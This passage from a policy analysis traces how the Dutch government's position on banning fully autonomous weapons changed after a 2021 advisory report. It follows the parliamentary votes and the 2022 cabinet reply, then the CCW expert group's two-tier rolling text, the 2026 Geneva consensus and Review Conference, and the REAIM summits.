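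PAX's *Waarom een verdrag voor autonome wapens noodzakelijk is* ("Why a treaty on autonomous weapons is necessary"), published in 2021 before the advisers finished their report, shows that too narrow a ban was a risk. PAX objected that existing Dutch policy described a fully autonomous weapon as one that learns, makes its own rules of behaviour and escapes human control. PAX argued that no army would want such a weapon, so rejecting it still allowed many other undesirable weapons.

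The cabinet's solution was to distinguish weapons that can be developed and used in accordance with existing international law from weapons that cannot. The ban would cover only the second group, and its purpose would be to preserve human judgment. This would protect the Goalkeeper without listing it as an exception. But states would still disagree about which weapons are banned, because they disagree about what existing law requires. A government that considers its own weapon lawful would conclude that the ban does not apply to it.

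The ministers had two further conditions. They thought the ban would be effective only if the states developing autonomous weapons joined. They also wanted the Dutch military to be able to study, with allies, fully autonomous weapons that potential adversaries had or might acquire, including those that violate international law.

The wish to study such weapons is understandable, since it is difficult to defend against a weapon without knowing how it works. But it is in some tension with the advisers' proposal to ban development as well as use. Taking apart a captured drone is clearly research, while building a working copy to test a defence looks a lot like development, and the cabinet did not say how it would distinguish the two. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets states keep small quantities of banned chemicals for research into protection. A treaty on autonomous weapons could include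 a similar exception, although software is much easier to copy and put to use than a few kilograms of nerve agent.

### Does investment undercut the ban?

The critics opposed only some kinds of investment. PAX argued that armed forces could get the military benefits of autonomy from weapons under meaningful human control. Belhaj saw great value in autonomous systems and only wanted to stop Dutch money from going to fully autonomous ones. In the debate of 13 December 2021, she agreed with Boswijk that the Netherlands needed its own defence industry. These stated positions are close to the advisers' position, though PAX would also have banned autonomous weapons that target people.

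PAX worried that without a treaty, unrestricted development would lead to an arms race and the weapons would spread. Any advantage would be limited and temporary, and someone might eventually use the same weapons against Dutch soldiers or civilians. PAX also pointed out that the law of armed conflict regulates how states use weapons in war, but not how they produce and spread them in peacetime. It wanted a strong treaty even if some major powers stayed out, because the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions had shown that a norm can influence states that have not signed.

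Boswijk drew the opposite lesson from cluster munitions. More than a hundred countries had joined the treaty banning them, he said, but those that made and used the weapons had not. He thought the Netherlands might have more influence by using its expertise in artificial intelligence in its own defence industry. Kamp feared that Western countries would only weaken themselves if they showed restraint while an opponent did as it pleased. Earlier in the debate, according to the Tweede Kamer's draft record, Belhaj had argued for winning over as many countries as possible before states began to say they needed the weapons because others had them.

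MPs also pressed Belhaj on missiles. Jeroen van Wijngaarden of the VVD said that a fully autonomous weapon might be the only defence against a missile flying at nine times the speed of sound. Laurens Dassen of Volt, a pro-European party, asked about attacks by many weapons at once. Belhaj first suggested that defensive weapons might not need meaningful human control, then asked for time to think, and finally said that the difference between defence and offence did not matter as long as states agreed on what control meant.

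The advisers gave a better answer, which was that people can exercise control beforehand by deciding where and when to switch a system on and by limiting it to incoming projectiles. If that counts as meaningful human control, stopping a fast missile does not require a fully autonomous weapon as the advisers define it. Van Wijngaarden's example would then be a reason to draft a ban carefully, but not to oppose one.

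A more serious problem is that little separates the weapons the advisers wanted to buy from those they wanted to ban. Belhaj said that the Kargu-2, a small Turkish armed drone, might be semi-autonomous, but that the human step was easy to remove. Kamp made almost the same point about the Israeli Harpy. He said it could require a person's permission when it detected a radar, but that it was a very small step to let the machine decide, which would make it a fully autonomous weapon without meaningful human control. By that standard, the Harpy as the advisers described it belongs under the ban, although they listed it as semi-autonomous.

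So money for a semi-autonomous weapon can also pay for most of a fully autonomous one. This does not make the investment wrong, since a state can keep the human step and its allies can insist on it. But other states would struggle to check whether a country was complying with the ban, because the difference between the two kinds of weapon may lie in software. PAX thought a treaty could provide for verification, for instance by a group of international experts. The advisers wanted developers to build in human control and the state to test for it, which would help with Dutch weapons but do little to reassure an adversary.

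The European Defence Fund shows that public money can come with conditions. According to the cabinet, the fund does not support lethal autonomous weapons that leave no possibility of meaningful human control over selecting and attacking people. It also excludes products that international law prohibits. But the first exclusion covers only attacks on people, so a weapon that hunts radars could fall outside it. An explicit international ban would make it much clearer whether the second exclusion applied.

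Timing is another problem. The advisers made investment conditional on regulation, but they also thought that rivalry between the major powers had made international agreement less likely. If the condition meant a treaty, the Netherlands might have to wait indefinitely to invest. They probably meant national supervision, since they wanted to link the investments to government oversight. In that case, the Netherlands could start investing immediately, while the ban would need the consent of other states. The critics' concern is strongest here, because investment could continue for years without progress on a ban.

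### The votes in parliament

At the December 2021 debate, Lisa van Ginneken of D66 proposed a motion asking the government to argue at that week's Review Conference for a protocol or treaty against fully autonomous weapons. Kamp advised against it. He wanted to study the new advice first, and he wanted the Netherlands to act as a bridge between the opposing camps. Van Wijngaarden said the Netherlands should side with its NATO allies, not with Pakistan and Zimbabwe, which supported a treaty. Belhaj responded that Germany, Spain, Belgium and Norway, all NATO members, wanted to combine prohibitions with regulation.

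Van Ginneken had her motion held over, so the House did not vote on it before the conference ended. According to the Tweede Kamer's voting record, the House rejected Van Wijngaarden's request that the cabinet take no new position until it had assessed the advice and debated it with MPs. The cabinet was therefore free to change its position in Geneva, but the House had not instructed it to.

After the cabinet's reply, Jasper van Dijk of the Socialist Party and Alexander Hammelburg of D66 proposed a motion asking the government to work with like-minded states towards a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons. Van Dijk had urged ministers in a 2022 Tweede Kamer committee debate to start work on a treaty. The House rejected the motion on 22 December 2022, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemming motie Autonome wapens* (2022). D66 voted in favour, while its coalition partners VVD and CDA voted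 against.

This looks odd, because six months earlier the cabinet had fully accepted the recommendation to seek such a ban. The phrase "like-minded states" may explain it. The cabinet wanted to negotiate in the CCW, where the major military powers take part, and doubted that a treaty without them would be effective. A coalition of like-minded states could go ahead without those powers, which PAX had recommended if the CCW failed. The vote left the cabinet's policy in place, but gave ministers no instruction from parliament to pursue a ban through such a coalition.

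## What became of the advice in Geneva and at the REAIM summits

The best evidence of the report's influence is the cabinet's reply. In that letter of June 2022, Hoekstra and Ollongren divided the states in the Geneva talks into four rough groups:

1. States that find existing law sufficient and want no further measures.
2. States that want existing law clarified, but are not (yet) willing to support a ban or new obligations, or to take a position on them.
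3. States that want to prohibit some weapons, for example fully autonomous ones, and set obligations for the rest.
4. States that want to ban a large number of autonomous weapons and impose far-reaching obligations on those that remain legal.

The ministers wrote that the Netherlands had long been one of the states that only wanted clarification. They did not name the group it was moving to, but a ban on fully autonomous weapons combined with rules for the others is the third position on their list. Diplomats call this the two-tier approach, which prohibits autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully and regulates the rest. The ministers also called their reply the new starting point of Dutch policy and said that in the GGE they would build on both the reply and the advice.

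The advice therefore changed the Netherlands' stated policy. It is harder to show how Dutch diplomats used it, and harder still to show that it affected any other country.

### Dutch positions since 2022

The Netherlands acted on the new policy within weeks, submitting a working paper to the GGE in July 2022 with Finland, France, Germany, Norway, Spain and Sweden. The seven states proposed to outlaw lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and to regulate other weapons with autonomous functions so that armies use them in line with humanitarian law. The advisers had recommended the same combination of a ban and regulation seven months earlier.

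The proposed ban was narrow, though. It would probably not cover the Harpy, because a commander decides to launch it and it is therefore not completely outside the chain of command. The advisers' level V would cover it. PAX's old objection that few armies would want a weapon outside their own chain of command also applies to the proposed ban.

The Netherlands' later statement *UNGA 1C80*, delivered at the UN General Assembly in October 2025, was vaguer. In it, the Dutch disarmament ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, recognised the "military necessity of autonomous capabilities" and said their use must comply with humanitarian law. He wanted clear, technology-neutral measures where existing law falls short, to protect the legal order and give industry a framework for responsible innovation. This resembles the advisers' combination of regulation and investment. He mentioned neither a ban nor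 meaningful human control, but little can be concluded from this because the statement was short and mostly about landmines and cluster munitions.

The cabinet and the advisers both had a CCW protocol in mind, though the cabinet was more doubtful about a treaty without the major military powers. Yet in the same 2025 statement In den Bosch reaffirmed Dutch commitment to the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, which states negotiated outside the CCW and which the United States and Russia never joined, so the Netherlands evidently sees some value in such treaties. He also regretted that several European countries were withdrawing from them, which shows that these treaties are fragile when a neighbour that never joined becomes a threat.

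### The Dutch chair and his rolling text

In den Bosch also chaired the GGE from 2024 to 2026. A chair has to find wording that every party can accept, so his proposals are not evidence of what the Dutch government wanted. The two roles were easy to confuse because he sometimes spoke in both on the same occasion, as in October 2025.

His position also limited what the Netherlands could sign. Late in 2025, Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted a paper on behalf of 42 CCW parties, who called the chair's draft a sufficient basis for negotiations and praised its two-tier approach. The Netherlands was not among them, but this is not a sign of disagreement, since it could hardly have publicly judged its own ambassador's draft.

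The draft responded to a 2023 mandate in which the CCW parties gave the GGE three years to agree on "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The GGE was to work out what an agreement would contain without deciding whether it would be a treaty. In den Bosch introduced a "rolling text" in 2024 and revised it as the talks went on. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists versions or partial revisions from November 2024 and from March, May and September 2025.

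*IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, in den Bosch's 2025 briefing in New York, described the text's five parts: a working characterisation of the weapons, the application of humanitarian law, prohibitions and regulations, further measures, and responsibility.

The December 2025 version of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons integrated with technology that lets them find, choose and attack a target without intervention. The Harpy fits this definition. The Goalkeeper may fit it too, though In den Bosch acknowledged that delegations disagreed about whether to include existing defensive systems. Meeting the definition does not in itself make a weapon illegal, because the prohibitions come later in the text and cover only some of these weapons. This avoids the advisers' difficulty with the Harpy, which arose because they used "fully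 autonomous" both to describe a weapon and as a reason to ban it. The cabinet had already moved away from that approach in 2022, when it proposed to distinguish weapons by whether they can comply with the law.

In den Bosch asked whether it counts as human intervention if an operator merely takes a device out of its box before use. "Probably not," he said, but he found it hard to say where the line should be. In May 2025 he proposed the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", whereas the advisers had used the word "meaningful". "Context-appropriate" is closer to the cabinet's view that no single standard fits every situation, but it may not have come from Dutch policy. In den Bosch said he chose it because most delegations thought the necessary control depended on context.

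The 2025 text contained limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of an operation. It also referred to weapons that destroy or deactivate themselves, and to preventing a weapon from changing its own mission parameters without human judgement. These measures closely match the advisers' criteria. A common source is at least as likely an explanation as Dutch influence, because the advisers took their criteria partly from the Red Cross, which also takes part in the GGE. The Dutch ministers cited the Red Cross's position of May 2021 when they discussed the criteria.

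### The consensus of September 2026

Support for the rolling text grew, and by 4 September 2026 more than 70 states accepted the work as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). But the GGE needed the consent of all 128 parties. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) reported that before the final session Belgium had warned against a "consensus spree", in which states might delete one paragraph after another until the text had no practical effect.

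On 3 September In den Bosch presented a revised draft from which he had removed a paragraph. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he said some delegations would not accept the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken existing obligations. He said the paragraph could return in later negotiations. Austria regretted the deletion, noting that the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing, among other things. Switzerland called the draft the minimum it needed and thought, on a first reading, that it still contained clear prohibitions and effective regulation.

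The GGE adopted its report the next day. In den Bosch presented it the following week at a preparatory meeting, where he called the agreed elements "a monumental result", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements include a shared characterisation of the weapons, prohibitions and regulations under humanitarian law, a requirement of control and human judgement, and measures on accountability. Users must also be able to understand how a weapon will behave and what effects to expect, which is close to what the advisers meant by meaningful human control. The text is not binding, but the Dutch government welcomed the agreement as a significant breakthrough, according to The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026).

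At the preparatory meeting, Austria complained that a few states had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. France was satisfied that the report combined prohibitions with regulations, but said it lacked several elements, including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters.

From the advisers' point of view, the gap on mission parameters is serious. A weapon that can widen its own target list or search area is the clearest case of one no longer under human control, and the French definition of semi-autonomous weapons that the advisers used excluded it. Panama noted the lack of practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control, much as the advisers had found the Guiding Principles too vague in 2021. Italy noted that people could exercise control "directly or indirectly". That fits the advisers' idea of control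 spread over a weapon's whole life, but it also allows a government to argue that careful programming is enough control.

The GGE's report also contains few direct obligations for the companies that develop these weapons, according to Willemsen (2026) in *Human Responsibility and Accountability*, an analysis for the think tank HCSS. The advisers had wanted such companies to design human control into their products. Governments can still require this in their own contracts, as recommendation 9 proposed, without waiting for an agreement in Geneva.

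### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference met from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do with the agreed elements. The large majority of states wanted a treaty, and midway through the week Stop Killer Robots put their number at 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The United States, Russia and Israel were among the states that resisted binding rules in the near future, according to Nieuws.nl's *Landen gaan werken aan regels voor autonome wapens* (2026).

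Their reasons differed. At the preparatory meeting, Russia had said that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, that states should decide for themselves how to exercise control, and that the GGE should remain a forum for discussion. The United States had praised the September report and asked for more time to work out how existing law applies, perhaps in specialised subgroups.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives a detailed account of how the mandate shrank. Løvold favours a treaty, and parts of the account rely on what delegates said in the corridors, but the sequence is specific:

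- Early in the week a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028.
- By Friday night the "protocol" had become an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements.
- At about two on Saturday morning, the text on the screen was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- By half past three, after Russian objections, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared.

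AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reported that the 128 parties agreed to do this work over the next two years. They left open whether the result will be binding. The conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, told AFP that the process should establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can regulate. His description still reflects the two-tier approach, but according to Løvold the mandate no longer contains the wording for it.

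In December 2021, just after the Dutch advisers had finished their report, the parties told the GGE to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (decision repeated in United Nations, 2022). Five years later, states are to elaborate an instrument rather than possible measures. The Swiss foreign ministry called this a significant step forward, in a press release quoted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Human Rights Watch told AFP it was disappointing. It certainly falls short of the explicit ban that the Dutch cabinet accepted as its goal in 2022.

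Neither AFP nor Løvold describes a distinct Dutch role in the final bargaining. In den Bosch had promised the conference his full support in September, both as outgoing chair and in his national capacity. He had also defended the slow route in 2025, arguing that a consensus with everyone on board was better than a quick fix with little support among the main military powers. With the November result, the major powers stayed in the process but kept their veto over binding rules. In den Bosch had told Reuters in March 2026 that some countries might pursue a separate treaty if the CCW failed to agree (Le Poidevin (2026), in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*).

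### The REAIM summits

The link between the advice and the REAIM summits is weaker. In their 2022 reply, the ministers announced an international conference to move military uses of artificial intelligence up the global agenda. They wrote that it would cover more than autonomous weapons and that they would draw on the advice where possible. The Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit in The Hague eight months later.

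| Summit | Outcome text | Endorsing states |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | About 60, including the United States and China |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | About 60, without China |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 of the 85 attending, without the United States and China |

None of these texts is binding, but several of the advisers' ideas reappear in them. The Call to Action warns that armies may be at a disadvantage if they adopt artificial intelligence too late, and may cause unintended harm if they adopt it too early, without enough testing. This is close to the advisers' case for investing and regulating at the same time. The Blueprint calls for human judgement and control over the use of force, and for personnel who can understand and explain what a system produces, much as recommendation 8 does. In A Coruña, states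 again stressed human responsibility, testing and training. But many defence ministries and NATO already used similar principles, so the resemblance does not prove that anyone borrowed from the Dutch report.

None of the three texts includes the ban. The Netherlands dealt with the ban in a separate forum, as its work at the UN General Assembly shows. In December 2024 the Assembly adopted resolution 79/239 on artificial intelligence in the military domain, which the Netherlands and South Korea had introduced. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, with a focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons, which had their own resolutions. The Secretary-General compiled the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) under resolution 78/241, and resolution 79/62 led to the New York consultations where In den Bosch gave his briefing.

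Keeping the summits separate from the question of a ban let the Netherlands work with states that reject one, but the three summits did nothing to bring a ban closer. A host that wanted a ban could have used its summit to gather support for one, though the United States would probably not have endorsed a call for a ban in 2023, and by 2026 most of the countries attending would not endorse even a set of general principles.

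### Why the Netherlands changed its position

The advice probably affected when the Netherlands changed its position, and in what terms, more than whether it did, because other pressures also favoured a change. The timing is well documented. Kamp waited for the advice before reconsidering Dutch policy, and his successors changed the policy in their reply.

The influence of allies is the most plausible alternative explanation. France and Germany had proposed a similar division between prohibited and regulated weapons in 2021, and Belhaj told the House that December that several NATO members favoured such a division. In June 2021 the Dutch cabinet had placed Sweden in the same middle group as the Netherlands, yet Sweden co-signed the working paper of July 2022 and was among the 42 states that supported the two-tier text in 2025. Sweden did so without a report from the AIV and the CAVV, and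 the Netherlands might have done the same without one.

The Red Cross's May 2021 position influenced both the advisers and the cabinet, as their criteria for human control show. It cannot explain the whole change, because the cabinet did not adopt the Red Cross's proposal to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

Parliament's role is less clear. Belhaj and the Koopmans motion kept the subject on the agenda. Ollongren, who replaced Kamp as defence minister in January 2022, came from Belhaj's party, D66, which may have made the cabinet more receptive. But the House never instructed the cabinet to seek a ban on fully autonomous weapons, and later voted down a motion to do so.

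Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, after the advice but before the cabinet's reply. The ministers cited "recent and current conflicts" only to confirm that the use of unmanned and autonomous weapons was growing, and concluded that Dutch forces needed such weapons and a defence against them. The war therefore explains the cabinet's enthusiasm for investment better than its acceptance of a ban.
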